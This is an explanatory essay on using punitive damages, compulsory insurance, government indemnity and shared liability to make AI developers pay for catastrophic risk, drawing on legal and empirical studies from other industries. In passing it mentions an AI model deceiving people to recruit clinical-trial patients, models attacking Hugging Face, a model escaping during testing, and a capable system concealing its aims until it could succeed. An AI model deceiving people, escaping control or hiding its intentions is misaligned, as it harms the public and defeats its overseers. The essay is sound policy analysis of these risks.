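Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also said the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill would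 be outside the lawsuit over a near miss, so this restriction may be a greater obstacle than the ratio.

Sharkey read *State Farm* more narrowly in 2003. She thought the court mainly objected to a state punishing conduct elsewhere, and that a state might still make a defendant pay for widespread harm within its borders. Even on that view, a state with a tenth of the potential victims could justify only $1 billion of the $10 billion. In *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013), she writes that the Supreme Court has since all but rejected economic deterrence as a basis for punitive damages, though states keep some freedom to adopt it as a goal of their own law.

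Weil's main reply, on AXRP, is that a statute would give developers advance warning, which might satisfy the court's concern about fair notice. McMichael and Viscusi (2022) argue that the Constitution also requires the amount of punitive damages to be predictable. Under a statute containing Weil's formula, developers would know that they might have to pay, but not how much, because experts' estimates of N could differ by a factor of 100. The amount would be more predictable under Hanson's formula.

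Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and require a major change throughout tort law. Weil largely agrees that this is a problem. He told AXRP that courts would probably not follow his advice, since they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are much better known. He has more hope for legislation, although he noted that statutes on tort liability almost always restrict it. He thinks legislators might see his proposal as moderate if they were also considering a ban on training more powerful models.

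### Asking a jury for the chance of a catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a jury would have to choose between them. Weil suggests that evaluators could list scenarios in which a particular system might cause a catastrophe. For each scenario, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing it and the chance that a capable system would do so. The total expected harm from these scenarios would give a minimum for N, since the evaluators would miss some. They should base their estimates on what the developer knew or should have known at the time, so that it could not reduce its damages by refusing to test.

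Weil also argues that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict a rule should be, and must make it earlier and with less evidence. By the time of a trial, jurors can learn from the particular way the system failed.

His third reply is that jurors don't have to be accurate, as long as their awards are right on average. However, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) found in *Assessing Punitive Damages* that people largely agree on how outrageous a company's behavior is but choose very different sums to punish it.

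Large random errors in punitive awards also weaken deterrence when a company's assets are limited. Suppose that nine juries in ten would award no punitive damages for the near miss in the example, and the tenth would award $100 billion. The average award would be $10 billion, which is the correct amount. But a developer with $50 billion in assets could pay only half of the $100 billion award, so its expected payment would be $5 billion, half the correct amount.

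Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and fears that developers will find strong legal teams a more reliable investment than safety. This is plausible because, in the example, a legal team that halves the expected award saves the developer $500 million on average, as much as a precaution that halves the risk. The developer hires the lawyers only if the accident happens, so a $200 million defense costs it $20 million on average, while it pays the full price of the precaution whether or not an accident happens. The developer would still buy some safety, but not the $300 million precaution, which would save it only about $250 million once the legal team had halved the punitive damages.

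The record of ordinary punitive damages is not encouraging either. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures in states with and without punitive damages, and found no significant deterrent effect. This is weak evidence against Weil's proposal, because existing awards do not track the risk a company took, and because a company that sells nationwide has reason to fear punitive damages wherever it is based. But the study suggests that large and unpredictable penalties may not make companies more careful.

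### Catastrophes without near misses

Punitive damages for smaller accidents can deter a catastrophe only if developers expect near misses. The near misses don't actually have to happen, Weil explained on AXRP, because a company that fears a huge award may prevent them all. But if a developer is confident that its system will either work well or escape its owners' control completely, the threat of paying for a smaller accident won't deter it.

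Weil says punitive damages for near misses can deter a catastrophe only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest amount a developer can insure. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably cannot deter the worst disasters. The $10 trillion example assumes 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, so the damages for each must be $10 billion. With ten per catastrophe, they would have to be $1 trillion each, which no developer could pay.

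The most extreme risks can make the award unaffordable even when near misses are common. Weil's example on AXRP also included a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million per life, that adds $80 billion to the $1 billion of expected harm, so the award for a near miss with a 10 percent chance rises from $10 billion to $810 billion. A developer with $50 billion would expect to pay $5 billion, which is far more than it would pay today but only about 6 percent of the expected harm. If a new safety method cut the risk of extinction in half without preventing the near miss, the award would still exceed $50 billion, so the developer would save nothing by adopting the method.

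Damages for a death largely leave out what life was worth to the person who died, so a court that applied current law literally would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. Weil expects courts to avoid this absurd result.

Some catastrophes seem more likely than others to follow near misses. Criminals who try to make a biological weapon with a model's help may fail several times, and hurt a few people, before anyone succeeds. An AI system that steals money to gain resources may get caught early. But a highly capable system that understood the consequences of failure might do nothing suspicious until it was likely to succeed. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his method fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give a warning. For these he would consider other policies, such as requiring government approval before release. Trout also doubts that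 courts could find enough smaller harms that are reliably linked to catastrophes, and would instead charge developers in advance for a government indemnity.

A court can add punitive damages only to a successful claim for compensation, so a near miss must also injure someone in a way the law recognizes. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not count if it caused only financial loss.

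### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

Developers could also respond by making near misses rarer without making catastrophe less likely. After the clinical trial case, for example, a developer might forbid its model to recruit patients but leave the model's tendency to deceive people unchanged. Weil acknowledged this danger on AXRP, and his formula partly guards against it.

In the $10 trillion example, suppose the developer cuts the chance of the $100 million accident from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. CT falls from $10 million to $1 million, so punitive damages rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. If the developer can pay in full, hiding the problem leaves its expected punitive damages at $1 billion. A developer with only $50 billion could pay only half the larger award, so its expected payment would fall by half. A developer that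 eliminated near misses would pay nothing, as Weil concedes.

This protection disappears if CT means the harm that actually happened. Punitive damages would then be $1 billion whenever the accident occurred. The developer could cut its expected payment from $100 million to $10 million by making the accident ten times rarer, without making the catastrophe any less likely. So juries would need to estimate how likely the accident was beforehand, as well as how much harm it did.

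A developer might also conceal a near miss. The threat of a $10 billion award would give it a strong reason to settle quickly and insist on secrecy. Regulators and other developers would then learn less from the accident. A duty to report serious incidents would make concealment harder.

### Who should receive the money?

The deterrent effect depends only on how much the developer pays, not on who receives the money. Giving all of it to the plaintiffs would be hard to justify, since each patient in the clinical trial would receive $20 million in punitive damages for a $100,000 injury. It might also tempt people to expose themselves to small harms from AI. Weil suggests sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. Hanson added in 2024 that victims should receive only part of it, with the rest going to "a much more diffuse recipient".

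In 2003, Sharkey found eight American states with laws that sent a percentage of punitive damages to a state or court fund. She argues that part of what courts call punitive damages is compensation to society, because it covers harm to people who are not parties to the case. In *State Farm*, these would have been the other policyholders the insurer had cheated. She would let such victims claim a share where a court can identify them, and would pay the money into a fund for that kind of harm where the harm is too diffuse.

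Sharkey's theory does not fully fit a near miss, because the potential victims of the catastrophe have not lost anything yet and have only been exposed to a risk they did not agree to. A fund could still benefit them by reducing the remaining risks, for instance by paying for safety research or defenses against engineered viruses. That would be closer to compensating them than a windfall for the few people hurt in the smaller accident.

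The plaintiffs still need a substantial share, so that they and their lawyers have a reason to prove the case and refuse low settlements. Suppose the victims of the $100 million accident would keep only 10 percent of the $10 billion in punitive damages. Winning at trial would bring them $1.1 billion, including compensation, but would cost the developer $10.1 billion. If it offered them $2 billion to settle, both sides would be better off and the fund would get nothing. A developer that foresaw this would expect to pay about a fifth of what the law intended. A legislature could prevent such deals by requiring the fund's consent to any settlement of a near-miss case.

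## Can compulsory insurance make companies pay for the risk in advance?

A developer that could never pay for a disaster can still pay an insurance premium. If the law required it to carry liability insurance, the insurer would owe victims money after a disaster and charge the developer for that risk beforehand. If the premium fell whenever the developer took more precautions, the developer would have a reason to guard against harm far larger than its own assets.

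Let C be the amount of cover. An insurer that knows the risk, and adds nothing for its own costs and profit, charges p(x)C. The company also stands to lose its own assets, A, so its expected cost is

x + p(x)(A + C),

as long as the harm is larger than A and C together. Accurately priced insurance therefore has the same effect on precaution as making the company richer by C. The table applies this to Ramakrishnan's developer, which has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion disaster.

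| Safety regime | Remaining risk | No insurance | $2 billion of cover | $20 billion of cover | $35 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $140 million | $500 million | $800 million |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $80 million | $260 million | $410 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $85 million | $175 million | $250 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $207 million | $225 million | $240 million |

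With no insurance or $2 billion of cover, the developer chooses the basic regime. With $20 billion, it chooses the advanced regime, which halves the risk, and with $35 billion, it chooses the comprehensive regime.

The developer would buy this cover only if the law required it. Under the basic regime, $20 billion of cover costs $200 million, and the disaster would still bankrupt the company. The payout would compensate victims but would not benefit the owners.

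A premium can also correct for a developer's overoptimism about risk. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) suggests that the most successful AI companies may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they move ahead while others hesitate. An insurer bases the premium on its own estimate of the danger, and insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure.

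Insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group that had suggested insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. An insurer pays only what its customer owes. If courts would make a developer pay for 2.5 percent of the harm that criminals do with its downloaded models, an accurate premium will reflect only that 2.5 percent.

### Moral hazard

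Insured companies may become less careful because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a $2 billion accident and can halve that chance for $30 million. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $50 million on average, so it takes the precaution. If the developer has full cover and the insurer can't tell whether it took the precaution, its premium is the same either way, so the precaution saves it nothing.

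Insurers can limit the problem in several ways, such as a deductible, which makes the customer pay the first part of any loss. In this example, the precaution would be worth buying again only if the deductible exceeded $1.2 billion. Weil would go further and have the insurer pay only after the developer has used up its own assets.

An insurer can also inspect a company and adjust its premium, or refuse to cover it unless it meets certain standards. The insurer might require a frontier developer to let outsiders test each model for dangerous abilities and to protect its models from theft. Many policies let the insurer refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent. In a compulsory scheme, that could leave victims with nothing, so the law could require the insurer to pay them and then let it recover the money from the company.

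But an insurer can also cut its costs by helping customers avoid blame. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers that supplied lawyers after a breach. The lawyers sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next breach. Strict liability makes this tactic less useful, since victims don't need to prove negligence.

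### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers wrote many of today's business policies before generative AI became common, so these policies often cover AI without mentioning it. Insurers are now moving to exclude it. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests by April. A ready-made exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on January 1. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

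Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Still, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers in July as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

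Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. CFC added such cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that the insurer itself evaluated. CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Frontier developers can buy more insurance, but not nearly enough for mass harm. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.15 percent of a $200 billion disaster. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

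Insurers are cautious partly because AI losses could all occur at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burned warehouse because most of its other customers' warehouses haven't burned. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week. Insurers also have little idea what a typical claim will cost. CSIS lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's false answer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

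A rich developer without cover still has a reason to be careful, since it has to pay for its own accidents. It may even be more careful than an insured developer, because insurance creates moral hazard. But the lack of cover is a problem for any government that wants to make insurance compulsory, because a developer that can't find the required insurance has to stop work.

### Trout's narrow mandate

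Trout's December 2025 article on regulation by insurance proposes a mandate designed to address this problem. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance services and could benefit from laws that increase demand for them. The article says the company did not fund the research, and Trout did the work before joining.

Trout expects insurers to do little to improve safety where customers are the likely victims, because market pressure already encourages developers to protect them. Insurers could do much more to prevent rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, such as a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes. As support, Trout cites studies of pollution insurance, which found that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills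 seemed to make them safer.

Trout treats $20 billion as the limit of commercial cover. A company needs several policies to reach it, since even the largest, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each. The limit for an unfamiliar AI catastrophe is far lower. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, compared with the 0.05 to 0.5 percent that cyber insurance typically costs. Trout expects that few insurers, if any, would offer much more than $500 million.

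The proposed mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and the policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological, chemical and nuclear harm. Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that makes thousands of businesses buy perhaps $100 million of cover for every kind of AI accident. Under the broad mandate, competing insurers would exclude the catastrophes if the law let them, and would probably wait for claims before studying the risk closely.

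Since ordinary insurers would not sell the required policies, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. A developer could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because paying a captive keeps the money inside the company and nobody independent checks the risk.

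The cover Trout suggests is too small to change behavior through its price alone. In the table above, the developer with $2 billion of cover still chooses the basic regime. The proposal therefore depends on the insurer inspecting developers and refusing to cover careless ones. A sole insurer would have great power over developers, because a developer it rejected could not legally operate.

A mutual's inspectors could draw on the developers' expertise, but the mutual might not use that power fully because the developers would also vote on how strict it should be. Trout acknowledges a related danger under negligence law, where courts judge care partly by industry practice. If one customer adopted a new safety method, all the others could face claims of carelessness for not using it, so a sole insurer might resist the method. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

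A mutual with few members would also have little money at first. If five developers each paid $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, one disaster that used the full cover would consume two years of premiums from all five. The mutual would need substantial capital from its members or backing from other insurers.

### What happened with cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyber insurance market grew but did little for security. Many people had expected insurers to make computer systems safer. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and reward companies that adopted them.

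Cyber insurers had trouble judging how secure a customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not how well. They generally set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same. They also lacked good data, because many victims never reported attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to steep price rises. Many insurers excluded the worst cases, such as attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure.

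Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern, because an AI model is even harder to assess than a computer network. If they are right, the calculation at the start of this section no longer holds. Suppose the insurer charges Ramakrishnan's developer a flat $200 million for $20 billion of cover, whatever safety regime it uses. The premium then doesn't affect the choice between regimes, so the developer returns to the basic one.

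Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second login step. Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of the premiums they collected. That is good evidence that insurers can set premiums high enough to cover their losses, but they can do this without making customers safer.

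Trout's better reply is that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity. If a developer pays more as it sells more AI, it has a reason to expand more slowly. A premium based on sales would do little to prevent accidents before release, when a model has no sales. A premium based on the computing power used in training would cover that stage, but a careful developer would still pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount.

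Both sides agree that insurers need better information. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) describes a September 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Trout considers the law a step in the right direction.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has required liability insurance for nuclear power, a potentially catastrophic technology, since 1957. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year because private insurers would not fully cover nuclear plants at a price utilities could pay, and it has since extended the act to 2065.

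The act requires operators of large plants to buy the most liability insurance available, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. Contributions for all of the roughly 95 reactors would raise about $15 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond the insurance and these contributions, and Congress decides whether to help the remaining victims.

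European countries in the Paris Convention also pay compensation for nuclear accidents in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. It warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

Trout's 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent presents American nuclear insurance as a success. Only the operator is liable, and it must pay whether or not it was at fault, so insurers have little to gain from legal maneuvering. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums to their findings. A separate mutual insurer covers the utilities' own losses and requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry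 body that also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the risk better than the government did. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years.

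Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90 percent. Insurers' contribution is hard to isolate because federal regulators tightened their rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators gained experience over the same decades. The industry institute was also founded in 1979, more than two decades after the act. The record shows that insurance and close regulation can work together, but not how insurance would work alone.

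Weil objects that the cap does little to prevent a catastrophe, and critics also see it as a subsidy because it leaves the public to bear the worst losses. The shared contributions do little to reward safety at individual plants, since a well-run plant owes as much per reactor as a badly run one. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fee plants paid for federal protection, which depended on the reactor's maximum power, so operators could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

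Trout nevertheless wants a cap on liability for AI. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above its assets would reduce deterrence only a little while making insurance affordable. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful. That figure was reasonable for a startup in 2024, but it would protect three-quarters of the value of a company worth $800 billion, giving the company less reason to be careful than it has today.

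The comparison with nuclear power has other limits. CSIS notes that the act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, whereas people can run AI models almost anywhere. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to match the $15 billion that nuclear operators would contribute, each would owe $3 billion.

### Risks that no insurer can bear

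No private insurer could cover a pandemic that did trillions of dollars of damage, let alone human extinction. Trout proposed in 2024 that the government should insure AI developers against such disasters and charge them a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run had a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. A safety method that halved the risk would save the developer $500 million. Because the developer would pay before anything went wrong, the fee could encourage precautions even against a disaster that left no courts to award damages.

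A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, about its probability. To encourage honest answers, it would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose the survey asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a particular disaster. Each expert answers and also predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. If the average prediction is 30 percent but 45 percent say yes, "yes" is more common than the experts predicted, and those who chose it earn a bonus.

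The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who sincerely answers "yes" will usually expect that answer to be more common than other people predict, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a bonus. This holds only if most of the other experts are honest too. A developer facing a $1 billion fee has a reason to play down the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and making sure most respondents are independent.

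The method rewards surprisingly popular answers, which may not be accurate. If most experts made the same mistake, a disaster might not occur in time to correct them. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, the fee would have the same fault Trout finds in the nuclear fee.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests having investors price the risk. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond, and the money investors paid for it would go into a separate fund. The developer would pay them regular interest, but they would lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Investors would demand more interest from a developer they thought careless. The money would already be in the fund if the catastrophe occurred, but it would be limited to what investors had put in.

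*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, the other AI companies should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt competitor.

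Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer has adopted the basic regime and its rivals would owe $195 billion after a disaster. Moving the developer to the comprehensive regime would cost $190 million and save the rivals almost $1.8 billion on average. The rivals would gain by sharing their safety tools with the developer, or even by paying for the upgrade themselves. They might also agree on common standards and outside audits, and Friedman would favor exempting such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

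The developer's own incentive would not change, because it would lose its $5 billion either way. Friedman would normally make the rivals pay only after the developer had spent everything it had, so that the scheme did not encourage carelessness. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might make the world less safe, such as one close to a safety breakthrough. Such exceptions would bring back some of the moral hazard.

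Shared liability works only if rivals can find out what a developer is doing and make it change. AI companies guard their methods closely, and a struggling startup might ignore its competitors' complaints. A mutual insurer could solve part of this problem by making inspections a condition of membership. Shared liability would also give the largest companies a new reason to keep small competitors out, whether or not those competitors were dangerous.

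## Has liability made other dangerous industries more careful?

The effect of liability on care is hard to test, because places that adopt strict liability differ in other ways from places that don't, and the worst accidents are too rare for statistical comparison. Researchers have mostly studied smaller harms, such as chemical spills, leaking wells and surgical errors. The best studies look at a change in the law that affected some companies before others, or affected only some companies.

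### Splitting up to avoid paying

In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small firm owned by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River. The government fined the small firm $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32, and it never paid (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

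*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined how common such arrangements are by studying the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when companies' potential liability for workers' diseases rose sharply. Small firms entered at a higher rate in industries where more workers came into contact with suspected carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins suggested that large companies were shedding their most dangerous work.

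*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) offers another explanation. A small firm that could not pay for a disaster has lower costs than a rich one that could, so newcomers can win business even if no large company splits up. On either explanation, liability moved dangerous work to firms with little to lose. But hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change liability caused.

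Oil shipping is a similar example. In 1990 Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. One Texas trader offered, for ten cents a barrel, to own refiners' oil while it was at sea and so bear the liability. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that the share of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991, though much of that increase may have come before the law changed.

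Strict liability may still reduce pollution overall. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up less serious toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. Alberini and Austin compared the severity of chemical spills across states and years. They found a benefit from strict liability only after accounting for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. That correction is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how well they modeled states' decisions to adopt strict liability.

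### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, allows a cleaner test of whether liability makes companies more careful. Some federal appeals courts had made parent companies pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent had to pay as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents more protection in the regions those appeals courts covered and changed little elsewhere.

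*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions released 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution into the ground than comparable plants elsewhere. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer improvements to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care. The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as the theory predicts.

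The ruling mattered only if a subsidiary couldn't pay, and other pollution laws still applied, which may partly explain why an effect of 5 to 9 percent looks small beside the tenfold increases in risk in the earlier worked examples. The study also measures pounds of routine pollution, which may respond to liability differently from the risk of a sudden disaster.

Companies with more layers of subsidiaries also seem to pollute more. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons.

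### Texas oil wells before and after compulsory bonds

The most detailed evidence on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause comes from Texas. Oil and gas wells can pollute groundwater or blow out, and owners are supposed to plug them with cement when production ends. In 2001 more than 5,000 companies produced oil or gas in the state, and four-fifths of them had annual revenue below about $1.4 million. Many could avoid paying for a ruined site by declaring bankruptcy.

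That year, Texas required every producer to post a bond that the state could use if the company left environmental damage behind. Nearly all bought the bond from an insurer. A company with up to ten wells could meet the requirement with a $25,000 bond. An insurer might charge a safe operator $500 a year for that bond and an operator it considered risky $3,750. If the state claimed the money, the insurer could demand it back from the company, so the bond left the owner with more reason to be careful than ordinary insurance does.

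*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) examines the rule's effects by comparing companies that had just become subject to it with similar ones that had not. This was possible because each company had to comply when its annual license came up for renewal, on a date set by when it had first registered. The figures below come from the 2015 version, a chapter of Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*.

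The rule immediately pushed about 6 percent of producers out of business, in addition to the roughly 9 percent that left in a normal year. It pushed out an extra 12 percent or so of the smallest two-fifths of producers, while the largest fifth showed no effect. The producers that left had broken environmental rules 42 percent more often per well than those that stayed. Small producers that remained cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average.

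Safety improved too. The share of departing companies that abandoned unplugged wells fell by about half. Blowouts fell by 44 percent in a simple before-and-after comparison and by 67 percent after Boomhower adjusted for trends over time. Blowouts fell by 62 percent even among producers that stayed in business throughout, so most of the improvement did not come from the worst companies leaving the industry.

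These safety results are less certain than the ones on departures, because they compare the years before and after the law, and something else may also have changed. Boomhower found no similar sudden drop in blowouts in neighboring Louisiana. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that, in the published study, violations of water-protection rules also fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, which could already have paid for their damage. A general improvement in the industry would probably have shown up in both groups.

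The bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Large companies can also still pass their old wells to small ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's summary of their results, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years after a sale than idle wells that had not changed hands. The gap was about 9 points for wells that went from a large company to a small one.

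Some of these sales are sensible, because a small company may be able to run an old well more cheaply and keep it producing. But a seller also benefits if the buyer goes bankrupt before paying to clean up the well. A liability rule that applied only to the largest AI developers would likewise encourage them to move their riskiest experiments to startups.

### Safer products or fewer products?

Product liability might encourage companies to invent safer products or discourage them from inventing anything. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At the average level of liability, these costs raised the share of revenue spent on research by 15 percent. At very high levels, they reduced it. The study does not show how much of the extra research made products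 safer, and industries with high liability costs may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

The damage from very high liability can spread to suppliers. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants made with Teflon from DuPont. Many of the implants failed, and when Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only the raw material. DuPont won nearly all the cases but decided the implant business was not worth the lawsuits. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices.

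If an AI developer went bankrupt after a disaster, victims would have a similar reason to sue the richer companies that supplied its chips and data centers. A cloud company can at least ask how a customer tests its models, and might refuse to serve a careless one. But if suppliers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they may raise prices for all developers, as cyber insurers did for their customers.

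Polinsky and Shavell, whose theory of punitive damages underlies Weil's, doubt that product liability makes products much safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they point out that customers avoid dangerous products and that regulators already set standards for many such products. They reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found little sign that lawsuits had made any of them safer. They also estimated that each dollar a victim receives costs more than a dollar in legal expenses.

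Three products are a small sample, and the argument about customers does not apply to strangers. Small aircraft illustrate the difference between the two groups. In 1994 Congress largely ended manufacturers' liability for accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Pilots and owners have some control over how safely a plane is flown and maintained, but someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no such control over the AI model involved.

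### Doctors and patients

Medicine has produced more studies of liability than any other field, because American states have often changed how much injured patients can recover. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Michelle Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

Studies using two newer methods reach different results. One of them, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, 2022), examined five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common there than in comparison states. The sample is small, and hospitals may also have changed how they recorded injuries.

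*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment but family members treated there could. The hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to those patients. This suggests that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits is wasted, although a small increase in rare injuries would be hard to detect.

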